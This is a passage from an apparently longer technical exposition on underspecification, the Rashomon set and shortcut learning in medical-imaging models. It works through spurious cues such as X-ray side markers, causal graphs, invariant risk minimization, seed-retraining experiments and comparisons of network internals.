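Statisticians described this situation before deep learning became common. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called it the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses to a crime report the same facts but tell different stories. In his simplest example, a regression uses five of 30 measurements, which can be chosen in about 140,000 ways. Many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, but they imply that different measurements matter. Breiman also trained a small neural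 network 100 times from different random weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error.

Researchers now call the set of near-optimal models the Rashomon set, a term that D'Amour (2021), in *Revisiting Rashomon*, traces to *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018). It is

$$\{f\in\mathcal F:\ L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

where $\mathcal F$ is the class of models under consideration, $L$ is the average loss, $f^*$ is the best model in the class and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance, such as one percentage point of accuracy. Definitions differ over $L$. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses the loss on the training data, while *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) also defines a version with the expected loss on new cases from the same source.

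D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, define $\mathcal F^*$ as the set of models that a particular training pipeline could return and that have near-optimal expected loss. They call the pipeline underspecified if there are many such models. These models may behave differently on data from elsewhere. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, treat the Rashomon effect as nearly the same idea, except that its definition doesn't mention such data.

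D'Amour argues that $\mathcal F^*$ has grown as models have improved, because the gains in accuracy came from ever larger families of models. One might have hoped it would shrink, since a model that imitates nature closely enough may have to work the way nature does.

Even a model of the right form can be underspecified. D'Amour and colleagues use a standard model of an epidemic, in which infected people pass the disease on at a rate $\beta$ and stay infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in the epidemic, cases grow at the rate $\beta-1/D$, so the early counts determine only that difference. Both $\beta=0.3$ with $D=10$ and $\beta=0.7$ with $D=2$ give growth of 0.2 a day, but at the peak, about 30% of the population is ill under the first pair of values and less than 5% under the second. More early counts wouldn't help much to tell the two pairs apart, but a study of how long patients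 stay infectious would.

### An opacity and a marker

Suppose a hospital has X-rays of 100 patients with pneumonia and 100 without, and the only cues are a lung opacity (a cloudy patch) and a side marker. Each cue matches the label in 90% of cases, so 90 of the sick patients have an opacity and 90 of the healthy ones don't, and likewise for the marker. The cues are independent given the label, which means that among the sick patients, those with a marker are no more likely than the others to have an opacity, and the same goes for the healthy ones. The patients then divide as follows:

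| Cues in the image | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity and marker | 81 | 1 |
| Opacity only | 9 | 9 |
| Marker only | 9 | 9 |
| Neither | 1 | 81 |

A rule that follows the opacity and a rule that follows the marker are each right for 180 of the 200 patients, or 90%. Using both cues is no more accurate, because wherever the cues disagree, half of the patients are sick and half are healthy. For example, a rule that diagnoses pneumonia only if both cues are present is right for 81 sick and 99 healthy patients, also 90%.

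In a second hospital, half of the patients have a marker, whether or not they have the disease. The opacity rule is still right 90% of the time, but the marker rule's accuracy drops to 50%, and the accuracy of the rule that requires both cues drops to 70%.

Now suppose the marker matches the label in 95% of cases at the first hospital. When the cues disagree, the marker matches the label about twice as often as the opacity does, so the most accurate rule uses only the marker. That rule is correct in 95% of cases at the first hospital and 50% at the second. If instead both cues always match the label, as they did for Networks A and C, the two middle rows of the table are empty, and the opacity rule and the marker rule give the same answer on every training example.

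Models with the same accuracy can also differ in log loss (cross-entropy), which depends on how confident their predictions are. In the first case, where each cue matches the label in 90% of images, a model that uses only the opacity achieves its lowest log loss, 0.325, by predicting a probability of 0.9 when the opacity is present and 0.1 when it is absent. A model that uses both cues can predict 0.988 when both are present, 0.012 when neither is and 0.5 when they disagree. This lowers the log loss to 0.179 and raises the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97. Training on log loss therefore pushes a network towards using the marker as well, even though accuracy doesn't improve. At the second hospital, the two-cue model's log loss rises to 0.572 and its AUC falls to 0.80, both worse than for the opacity alone.

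### Underspecified and structural failures

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model with a good held-out score can fail elsewhere. In an underspecified failure, a model that uses disease evidence would have scored just as well, but the pipeline happened to return one that uses a shortcut. In a structural failure, the shortcut scores higher, so even the best possible model on the training distribution uses it. Judged by accuracy, the marker rule is an underspecified failure if the marker and the disease evidence each match the label in 90% of cases. It is a structural failure if the marker matches in 95% and the disease evidence still matches in 90%.

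In a real case from dermatology, a network relied on the surgical ink that doctors had drawn around skin lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things about the patient that the photograph didn't show, so the most accurate model had to use the ink. But a model meant to help with diagnosis will see the lesion before anyone has drawn on it.

Retraining from new random seeds can help tell the two failures apart. Networks from the same pipeline should all share a structural failure, while an underspecified failure may appear in some and not others. D'Amour and colleagues used this logic in their experiments. The two failures also differ in how fixing them affects held-out accuracy. When both cues match the label in 90% of cases, replacing the marker rule with the opacity rule leaves held-out accuracy unchanged. When the marker matches in 95%, the same change lowers accuracy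 by five points, so a developer who picks models by held-out accuracy will reject the better model, which uses the opacity.

Whether the problem is structural or underspecified depends on the measure. By log loss, even the 90% case is structural, because a model that uses both cues scores better than one that uses only the opacity. The problem is underspecified by every measure only when both cues always match the label. More patients of the same kind would not help in any of these cases.

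Averaging many models, which Breiman proposed as a partial fix, would not solve the problem either. D'Amour objects that averaging contradictory causal models rarely gives the right answer. If we average the opacity rule and the marker rule and toss a coin when they disagree, the combined rule is right 70% of the time at the second hospital, compared with 90% for the opacity rule alone.

### Cases where disease and confounder come apart

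To separate the cues, the hospital needs sick patients without the marker and healthy patients with it. In causal inference, positivity is the requirement that every relevant combination has a probability above zero. D'Amour and colleagues attribute underspecified failures to a lack of positivity.

A common way to use such patients is to give them more weight in training. If $y$ is the label and $m$ records whether the marker is present, each patient gets the weight

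$$w=\frac{P(m)}{P(m\mid y)}$$

In the 90% case, half of all patients have the marker, so a sick patient with it gets a weight of $0.5/0.9\approx0.56$ and a sick patient without it gets a weight of $0.5/0.1=5$. After weighting, the marker predicts disease status correctly only half the time, while the opacity is still correct 90% of the time. If every sick patient has the marker, there are no sick patients without it to receive the extra weight. Even if one in 1,000 sick patients lacks it, that patient has a weight of 500, and the trained model depends on a few X-rays.

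Positivity makes the cues separable, but training may not separate them. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, both hospitals had sick and healthy patients, so positivity held for the hospital, but the hospital still predicted the label. Positivity also quickly becomes harder to satisfy as the number of confounders grows. Ten yes-or-no confounders have 1,024 combinations, and full positivity requires both sick and healthy patients in each.

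### How a confounder gets attached to the label

The reason the confounder and the disease occur together determines which extra patients would help. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) recommends drawing a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. If the diagnostic label comes from a laboratory test, the disease causes both the image and the label. No arrow runs from the image to the label, because editing the image wouldn't change the test result. If the label is a radiologist's reading of the image, an arrow does run from the image to the label.

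Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, split the image into disease evidence and features that reveal something else, such as the patient's age or the scanner used. Their "no-bias" criterion requires that the other features don't help predict the label once the disease evidence is known. Confounders and traces of treatment can violate this criterion.

One is a common cause. Age raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and also shrinks the brain in people who don't have it:

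$$\text{age-related shrinkage}\leftarrow\text{age}\rightarrow\text{disease}\rightarrow\text{disease-related shrinkage}$$

Comparing sick and healthy people of the same age would separate the two kinds of shrinkage. This requires a dataset that records everyone's age and includes some younger patients with the disease and some older people without it. Jones and colleagues would still let a model use age here because they expect age to remain associated with Alzheimer's in the clinic.

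Selection can produce an association even if the confounder and the disease are unrelated in the population. Both may affect who gets into the dataset:

$$\text{disease}\rightarrow\text{inclusion}\leftarrow\text{confounder}$$

*DISCERN* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact example. A disease $S$ and a background factor $B$ each take the values $+1$ and $-1$, independently and with equal probability. A study includes people with probability 0.9 if $S$ and $B$ match and 0.1 if they don't. Within the study, a rule that predicts the disease from $B$ alone is wrong 10% of the time. In a study with the opposite enrolment pattern, the same rule is wrong 90% of the time, although the disease has not changed. Researchers can address this by collecting data on the people the study left out, for instance by enrolling every consecutive patient, or by weighting the data if they know the inclusion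 probabilities.

A trace of treatment needs no outside variable at all, as with the chest drain:

$$\text{collapsed lung}\rightarrow\text{drain}\rightarrow\text{tube in the image}$$

X-rays taken before treatment can help separate the effect of the drain on the model's output from that of the collapsed lung, as can X-rays of patients who have a drain for some other reason. The data must therefore record when each X-ray was taken relative to treatment. Comparing only patients with drains achieves little if nearly all of them have a collapsed lung, because too few patients without one remain for comparison (a failure of positivity).

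The images and labels alone don't show which graph is correct. Jones and colleagues compare the Alzheimer's example with a skin-cancer dataset in which racial groups differ in their access to a dermatology clinic. In both, the disease is more common in some groups than in others. Making the model ignore group information would discard a real risk factor for Alzheimer's, but in the skin-cancer data it may remove a distortion caused by unequal access to care. They conclude that the choice requires knowing how the data came about.

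Sometimes the labels contain errors that more images won't fix. In another of their examples, software extracts the labels from radiology reports and makes more mistakes in one language than in another. Scanner artefacts that reveal the patient's location then predict the labelling errors, and those predictions will count as correct on a test set labelled the same way. The hospitals may have to relabel the images to one standard.

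### When nobody recorded the confounder

Computing the weight $P(m)/P(m\mid y)$ requires knowing $m$ for every patient. If nobody recorded $m$, we can't compute the weights or compare sick and healthy patients who have the same value of $m$.

In the example of Zhu and colleagues, suppose doctors take a measurement of the body, $D=S+B+\text{noise}$, where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. If $B$ is on record, they can subtract it, and the sign of $D-B$ gives the wrong diagnosis only 2.3% of the time under either enrolment pattern. Without $B$, the best they can do is use the sign of $D$, which is wrong 5% of the time in the original study and 45% of the time when enrolment reverses. A held-out test from the original study would also show the 5% error rate, which is unlikely to raise concern.

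A network may get more information about the confounder from the images than the researchers have. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* notes that networks can exploit subtle cues that people don't notice. A scanner setting can therefore affect the predictions even if it isn't recorded in any database.

Some methods instead try to adjust for a stand-in for the confounder. *Learning to Trim* (2026), which deals with software that answers questions about medical images, treats the confounder as unobserved and approximates it with a bank of learned anatomical features. Such a stand-in can miss the confounder or absorb some of the disease evidence, and without further assumptions we can't tell from the training data whether either has happened.

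Randomisation doesn't require knowing the confounder. If a hospital assigned patients to scanners at random, the disease would be independent of the scanner and of all its unrecorded settings, apart from chance imbalances. But nobody can assign age at random, and a later decision about which images enter the dataset could make the disease and the scanner associated again.

### Several hospitals as environments

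Another approach needs only a record of where each image came from. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of cow photographs from two countries, where 80% show green pasture in one country and 90% in the other. Because the link between cows and grass varies, it is probably spurious, whereas a cow's shape should be a reliable cue in both countries. Developers usually pool and shuffle the data before training, which discards the record of where each image came from. The paper proposes keeping the sources separate as "environments" and looking for cues whose relation to the label is the same in all of them.

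In the marker example, the environments are hospitals. Suppose the opacity matches the label in 90% of cases at both of two equally large hospitals, while the marker matches in 90% at one and 98% at the other. On the pooled data, the marker rule is 94% accurate and the opacity rule is 90% accurate. But patients whose images contain the marker have a 90% chance of pneumonia at one hospital and 98% at the other, while patients with an opacity have a 90% chance at both. The invariance requirement therefore rules out the marker and keeps the opacity.

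Formally, the method looks for a representation $\Phi$, a set of hidden factors computed from the image, such that

$$P^{e}(\text{sick}\mid\Phi(x)=h)=P^{e'}(\text{sick}\mid\Phi(x)=h)$$

for any two hospitals $e$ and $e'$ and any value $h$ that occurs at both. Ignoring the image satisfies this too if pneumonia is equally common everywhere, so the representation must also predict well. The practical version trains the network to minimise

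$$\sum_e\Big(R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\lVert\nabla_{w|w=1}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\rVert^2\Big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the network's whole output before it is converted to a probability, $R^e$ is the loss at hospital $e$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of invariance relative to accuracy. The second term measures how much a hospital could lower its loss by multiplying all the outputs by a number $w$. A model that relies on the marker is overconfident at the 90% hospital or underconfident at the 98% one, so this term penalizes it.

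This works even if nobody recorded the marker, but it requires strong assumptions. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) stresses that the spurious association must vary between environments. If every hospital drains collapsed lungs at the same stage, the tube predicts the diagnosis as consistently as the disease evidence does, so it passes the test.

The disease evidence must also have a stable relation to the label, and in diagnosis it often doesn't. In the regression that Arjovsky and colleagues work through, the reliable cue is a cause of the quantity to be predicted. An opacity is an effect of pneumonia, so what it implies depends on how common pneumonia is. If half of the patients are sick, an opacity that matches the label in 90% of cases means a 90% chance of pneumonia. If only one in ten is sick, it means a 50% chance:

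$$\frac{0.1\times0.9}{0.1\times0.9+0.9\times0.1}=0.5$$

A strict invariance requirement would then rule out the opacity too. Because the labels are known, researchers can correct for this by weighting each hospital's data to the same proportion of sick patients. Correction is harder when the disease looks different from place to place. Jones and colleagues give the example of one region referring patients for ultrasound earlier than another.

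Finally, there must be enough hospitals, and they must differ in the right ways. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) points out that every representation passes the test when there is only one environment. It also shows that with several environments, a representation can combine unstable cues so that they look stable across all of them, and achieve a lower loss than the invariant representation. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) examines when invariance across the training environments carries over to new ones, such as a hospital that buys the model.

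Zhu and colleagues address selection with a more specific method, which compares at least three cohorts that enrolled patients differently. It estimates which combination of measurements shifts with enrolment and removes the evidence that comes from that combination, without anyone having to specify which measurements are background factors. In two simulations with reversed enrolment, the correction raised the AUC from 0.043 to 0.883 and from 0.265 to 0.825, but the method was given the true underlying variables, which a hospital would have to recover from its images. On real intensive-care records, where models trained on one database predicted deaths in another, the complete method improved the AUC over ordinary training by about 0.04, whichever database was used for training. The theory assumes that all cohorts record their patients in the same way, so it does not cover differences in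 scanners or side markers.

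## Retraining the same network from different random seeds

To measure how much networks differ in practice, researchers train the same network several times, changing only the random seed, and check that the resulting networks score about the same on held-out data. Then they either run the networks on data from elsewhere or compare their hidden factors. Running them on data from elsewhere can distinguish Network A from Network C in the token example, and comparing hidden factors can also distinguish A from B.

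### Fifty networks and some pixelated photographs

In the best-known experiment of this kind, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model, all from the same pretrained weights. They tested every copy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, on digitally degraded versions of them, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The table gives the average accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between copies.

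| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

How much the seed matters depends heavily on how the images are altered. For ResNet-50, the spread across seeds is more than 20 times as large on pixelated images as on ordinary ones, but only about three times as large on images with altered brightness.

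Scores on ordinary images barely predicted scores on degraded images. The correlations were weak, and all of their 95% intervals included zero, so the wider spread doesn't seem to come from some seeds producing better networks overall. The researchers also tested whether chance could explain the spread on ObjectNet by comparing it with the spread they would expect if errors fell on the networks at random. For ResNet-50, the actual spread was larger than expected (p = 0.002), while the spread on ordinary images was not significantly larger than expected (p = 0.203). Some copies were better at ObjectNet, but the researchers could not have identified them from their scores on ordinary images.

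Average accuracy also doesn't measure how often two copies disagree. A pair of ResNet-50s disagreed on 16.0% of the ordinary photographs and 50.9% of those in ObjectNet. For BiT, the figures were 6.4% and 25.3%.

D'Amour and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough for exact calculation,

$$f_W(x)=\theta^{T}\sigma(Wx)$$

in which the first layer's weights $W$ are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the readout $\theta$. As the numbers of examples, inputs and hidden units grow together, networks with different random $W$ end up with the same held-out error. Yet for any one of them there is a small shift, added equally to every input, that can roughly triple its error and hardly affect the others. That is a worst case, since finding the shift requires knowing $W$. It does show that the held-out error can be identical while each network has a weakness of its own.

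Arbitrary choices other than the seed can have the same effect. In another of their examples, 1,000 linear models predicted the pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many of the variants fall into groups of near-duplicates, and each model used a different selection from these groups. All the models did about equally well on British participants. Their performance varied far more on participants classed as non-British, and a model's rank in the first group only weakly predicted its rank in the second (a rank correlation of 0.135).

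### Ten retinal models, ten skin models

The first medical test used a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned it ten times on photographs from the United States and India, changing only the random initial weights at the fine-tuning stage. The training photographs came from four types of camera. On photographs from a fifth type, AUC varied more among the ten models than on the standard test set.

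Only 287 images came from the fifth camera, against 3,712 in the standard test, and scores vary more on a small test set. The researchers allowed for this and still found a larger spread on the fifth camera (p = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two of the models, checking, for example, whether about 70% of the patients given a 70% probability had the disease. Their calibration was nearly identical on the four familiar cameras but clearly different on the new one. This is decent evidence that the seed affects how a model handles an unfamiliar camera, but it comes from a single camera type, and we can't tell from it which cue the models handled differently.

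The evidence from dermatology is weaker. Ten models that classify skin conditions differed more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. For three of the four types tested, randomly regrouping the patients produced about as much variation. Only for type IV, with 798 images, did the spread look systematic (p = 0.03). Four independent tests would produce at least one p-value that low by chance about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory.

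None of these tests measured a named shortcut, but one of their language experiments did. They pretrained BERT, a language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. Then, for many professions, they checked whether each resulting model rated a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking". The correlation between these ratings and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the models, although all scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on the ordinary test. So the seed can change how strongly a model relies on a particular shortcut. Showing the same for a metal token would require varying the token.

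### The same test in later medical studies

Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the retinal experiment in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*. They trained a model to grade diabetic retinopathy four times, each with a different seed, on the public dataset APTOS 2019, and tested it on another, Messidor-2. They measured agreement with the reference grades using the quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises large mistakes more than small ones. The kappa was 0.882 ± 0.009 on APTOS images and 0.410 ± 0.057 on Messidor-2, so the spread between seeds was about six times as large on Messidor-2. Depending on the seed, the model caught 16% to 35% of the patients who needed referral.

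The external test set was the larger one this time (1,744 images against 366). A single model's confidence interval was only about a third wider on Messidor-2, so test noise probably doesn't explain a sixfold difference. Four seeds give only a rough estimate of the spread, however. Even with the same recipe and seed, a separate training session gave 0.442 on Messidor-2 instead of 0.455.

Segmentation models, which outline a structure in an image, show a similar pattern. Their usual score is the Dice coefficient, which is 1 if the model's outline matches the expert's exactly and 0 if the two don't overlap. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports results from five seeds for a model that outlines growths in the bowel. The standard deviation of the Dice coefficient across seeds was 0.005 and 0.006 on two datasets like those used in training, and 0.014 and 0.020 on two others.

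Variation between seeds makes it harder to compare methods. In *AdaSwitch3D*, a study of breast tumours in MRI scans from unseen centres, retraining with five seeds changed every method's Dice score by 0.044 to 0.057, more than most of the differences between methods. The proposed method beat its practical rivals with one seed but scored below several of them with another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds a term for seed variation to an existing formula for the probability that a claim of superiority is false, because two seeds of the same model can also differ significantly.

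The effect isn't universal. *Detector-Stage Failures Account for Most of the Increase in the External Deficit* compares two systems for outlining brain tumours on scans from African hospitals. For the core of the tumour, detectors that differed only in seed differed as much as the two systems did. For the whole tumour, the seed mattered far less than the choice of system. *Nanopath* (2026) trained two versions of a model for microscope images of tissue with three seeds each, and the standard deviations of the final score were only 0.0023 and 0.0004. That score combines several tests, so differences on individual tests may cancel out. Untrained networks with random weights scored 0.473 on the same scale, against 0.619 and 0.646 for the two trained versions. The untrained networks may have done so well because of shortcuts in the patient groups, useful simple image statistics or flaws in the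 evaluation, and the experiment doesn't separate these.

### One patient, fifty models

Average scores give little information about any single patient. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 models for each combination of four architectures and five kinds of image: abdominal CT, blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and X-rays. The models in each group started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the last layer. The researchers then trained all the layers.

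In 19 of the 20 groups, no model was significantly less accurate than the best one, partly because some of the test sets aren't sensitive enough to detect differences between models. In one breast-ultrasound group, accuracies differed by up to 16 percentage points without being significantly different. Validation scores also predicted test scores poorly, so choosing the run with the best validation score was close to choosing one at random.

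Next they counted the images whose diagnosis depended on which of the 50 models was used. The share ranged from 1.2% for one architecture on blood cells to 50% for another on breast ultrasound. These were ordinary held-out images from the same source, so the disagreement isn't evidence of a shortcut. Models can disagree because an image is ambiguous or because they are poorly trained. Either way, it is a problem for the patient, because a different seed could have changed the diagnosis.

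Lockfisch and colleagues suggest running several models and passing the case to a doctor when their diagnoses differ. This works for the unstable cases, but some images got the same wrong diagnosis from every model, so this method would not send them to a doctor.

### Matching units across networks

Two networks that disagree about an image must differ internally. In *Representational Multiplicity Should Be Exposed, Not Eliminated*, Heljakka, Trapp and colleagues (2022) measured differences in predictions separately from differences in representations. They compared the representations of whole layers, using a method that first finds the linear combinations of units that agree best between two networks, so reordering or rotating the units doesn't change the result.

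On small image datasets, training with low learning rates (smaller weight changes per step) or large batches produced networks that were more alike inside and agreed more in their predictions. The researchers then compared the networks on the 1,000 images where they disagreed least. Across training settings, differences in the hidden layers on those images tracked disagreement on the full dataset, while the small amount of prediction disagreement on them did not. Comparing hidden layers can therefore reveal signs of disagreement that a small test misses. But networks such as A and B differ inside and agree on every input, so Heljakka and colleagues go too far in claiming that any internal difference implies some input on which the predictions differ.

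An earlier study compared individual units. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four networks of the AlexNet type on ImageNet from different initial weights and reached accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%. For unit $i$ of one network and unit $j$ of another, with activations $X_i$ and $Y_j$ across the validation images, they computed the correlation

$$c_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[(X_i-\mu_i)(Y_j-\mu_j)\big]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}$$

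where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are each unit's mean and standard deviation. Then they paired the units to make the correlations as high as possible. Correlation ignores scale and pairing ignores order, so the method sets aside the two harmless changes that every ReLU network allows.

In the first layer, the best-matched units had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Every layer examined had some units with a near-perfect counterpart in the other network and some with none. On average, units matched most closely in the first layer and least closely in the fourth.

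Two networks can carry the same information even when a unit in one has no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suggest, for example, that one network might use six units for faces and another five, which would leave one unit unmatched. When they predicted a unit in one network from a few units in another, they found that small groups of units often span the same space in both networks but divide it up differently.

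Liang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Knowledge Consistency Between Neural Networks and Beyond*, allow more complicated translations. They train a third network $g$ to reconstruct one network's features $x^*$ from another's features $x$:

$$x^*=g(x)+x^{\Delta}$$

The more non-linear layers $g$ needs, the looser the match, and $x^{\Delta}$ is whatever can't be reconstructed at all. Liang and colleagues usually treat the consistent part as reliable knowledge and the rest as noise. That may be reasonable for their photographs of birds and dogs, but it could go wrong in the pneumonia data, because a metal-token detector that every network learned would count as reliable.

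### Two ways to draw a skull

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that each generate a single image. Each network takes a pixel's position and distance from the centre as input and outputs the pixel's colour, so running it on every pixel produces an image of its complete behaviour. Plotting a hidden unit's output at every pixel likewise shows that unit's response to every possible input.

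One of the networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked from a set of 15. The software then made random changes to the networks that drew them to produce the next set. Nobody had set the skull as a target. The researchers rewrote the network in ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They then gave a second network the same layers and random weights, and trained it in the conventional way to reproduce the skull, until the two pictures looked identical.

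The two networks draw the same skull, but their hidden units differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network's hidden layers are a patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can open the skull's mouth or make it wink, while in the trained one it produces a meaningless distortion. To check whether the trained network was just a rotated version of the evolved one, Kumar and colleagues also moved all the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on how the units are arranged. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one still didn't.

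The two networks were produced in different ways, so this is not a seed experiment. The comparison uses three images and relies largely on judgement by eye. It does show that networks people actually produced, and not only constructions such as the elephant network, can behave identically but be organised very differently. For a patient, the difference would matter only once someone modified the network, for instance by fine-tuning it at a new hospital. Whether a tidier diagnostic network would adapt better is still a guess.

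### Swapping activations

Comparing units' responses doesn't show which units affect the output. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this by intervening. They trained 30 small recurrent networks, each with six hidden units that carry information forward as the network reads a sequence one item at a time. The networks read six binary digits and reported after each one whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. There are only 64 such sequences, so the networks give the same answers to every possible input on this task.

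To find the units that carry information about whether the number of ones so far is odd or even, the researchers ran a network separately on the first three digits of two sequences. Suppose the first opening is 101, with an even number of ones, and the second is 100, with an odd number. They replace the activations of some units in the first run with those from the second, and the network then reads the ending 010. The full first sequence, 101010, has an odd number of ones, so if the network now answers "even", the replaced units carried the information. The researchers repeated this for all 512 combinations of two openings and an ending, and looked for the smallest set of units whose replacement gave the expected answer more than 90% of the time.

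Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. The exact counts depend on the cut-off. In one network the count fell from four to three between two training checkpoints, because the best set of three had just passed 90%. The cut-off is also less strict than it sounds, because half of the combinations have two odd or two even openings and succeed without any swap. Still, the networks clearly spread the information over their units in different ways while giving the same answers.

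He and colleagues ran a similar experiment on five GPT-2 language models trained with different seeds, using sentences that the model has to complete with the correct one of two names. They swapped the outputs of attention heads, the parts of a language model that bring in information from earlier words. All five models needed two heads with a 90% cut-off, while some needed two and others three with a 95% cut-off.

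They also proved that tests of inputs and outputs can be completely uninformative about the mechanism. In their example, one network has four noisy units, and at each step every unit computes whether an odd number of the other three are on. The input is the state of unit 1, and the output is the state of unit 1 two steps later. After one step, the input has affected units 2, 3 and 4. After the second, unit 1 combines all three, the other starting values cancel, and what remains is the input plus noise. The units are right with probabilities 0.78, 0.80, 0.83 and 0.85. Doubling each probability and subtracting 1 gives the factors in the formula for how often the output equals the input:

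$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.56\times0.60\times0.66\times0.70)\approx0.578$$

The other network is a plain chain that copies the input twice, each time correctly with probability 0.697:

$$\tfrac12\,(1+0.394^2)\approx0.578$$

An experimenter who sets the input and reads the output will see the output match the input 57.8% of the time with either network. Each result is equally probable under both networks, so even a million trials would not change the odds of which one is being tested. If the experimenter also records one suitable internal unit, the odds reach 20 to 1 in favor of the right network after about 17 trials. Recording all four internal units gives the same odds after about four trials.

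The proof is about networks that behave alike, as A and B do, so it doesn't rule out using images to test whether a pneumonia model relies on the token. The example also assumes that the experimenter knows the two candidates, but nobody knows the candidates for a hospital's model.

### Do large models converge?

Such differences may shrink as models improve. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh and colleagues, 2024) argues that larger and more capable networks come to represent the world in increasingly similar ways, even when some learn from images and others from text. Huh and colleagues compared representations by checking whether two networks place the same items close together.

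Some of the seed experiments suggest the same thing. The BiT models disagreed with each other less than half as often as the ResNet-50s, although the BiT models had also started from shared weights. Lockfisch and colleagues found that a larger version of one architecture raised accuracy on retinal scans from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 models agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate (82.8% against 83.0%), and agreement hardly changed. They conclude that higher accuracy, rather than size itself, makes the models agree more.

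Kumar and colleagues challenge the belief that representations improve with scale, and cite Huh's paper as one source of that belief. They argue that a network can perform perfectly and still be disorganized internally, and that larger models may show fewer outward signs of this even when the disorganization remains. That may be true, but it makes their hypothesis hard to test on large models, where nobody can look at every unit as a picture.

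These findings conflict less than they seem to because they describe networks at different levels. Two networks can place the same images close together even when their individual units respond differently. Li and colleagues found both shared spaces and unshared units in the same pair of networks. The convergence Huh describes is therefore compatible with the different unit counts He and colleagues reported. Convergence also doesn't show that a medical model reads disease, since networks trained on X-rays from the same hospitals could converge on the token.

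### When every seed agrees

Changing the seed samples only part of the near-optimal set, as D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge. It samples even less when the networks start from the same pretrained weights, as they do in most of the medical experiments. If one training run in twenty avoided the token, there would be about a 60% chance that all of ten runs used it, and still an 8% chance that all of 50 runs did. The training method may also never reach some solutions from any seed.

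Disagreement between seeds is therefore more informative than agreement. If models with equal held-out scores behave differently on images from a new camera, the pipeline is underspecified. Similar behavior doesn't establish that the models rely on signs of disease, because they may all share a structural failure.

Real networks share many of their mistakes. Two ResNet-50s each misclassify about 24.1% of ImageNet's test photographs but disagree on only 16.0%. Both are therefore wrong on at least 16% of the photographs, which is about two thirds of each network's errors. In Boumeshed and colleagues' study, kappa fell by an average of 0.47 from APTOS to Messidor-2, about eight times the standard deviation between seeds on Messidor-2, so most of the loss was common to all four models. That loss could come from a shared shortcut, different patients and cameras, or different grading standards,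 and training a fifth model wouldn't show which.

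## Experiments with planted cues and with training against a known cue

When every retrained model makes the same mistakes, comparing the models doesn't reveal which cue they share. An experimenter who plants a cue in the training data knows what it is and how often it matches the label. Testing a model on data where the cue no longer predicts the label then shows how much the model relied on the cue.

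Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, measured how much a model relies on a cue by shuffling that cue among the test examples and leaving everything else unchanged. With two equally common classes, a model that depends only on that cue drops to 50% accuracy, and a model that ignores it scores the same as before. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. One class paired a zero with a car and the other paired a one with a truck, so either half was enough to tell the classes apart.

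Four standard image networks, including the DenseNet-121 design used in the pneumonia study, reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. Shuffling the photographs had practically no effect on their outputs. Without the digits, one of the four designs could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy, so the photographs were not too difficult to classify.

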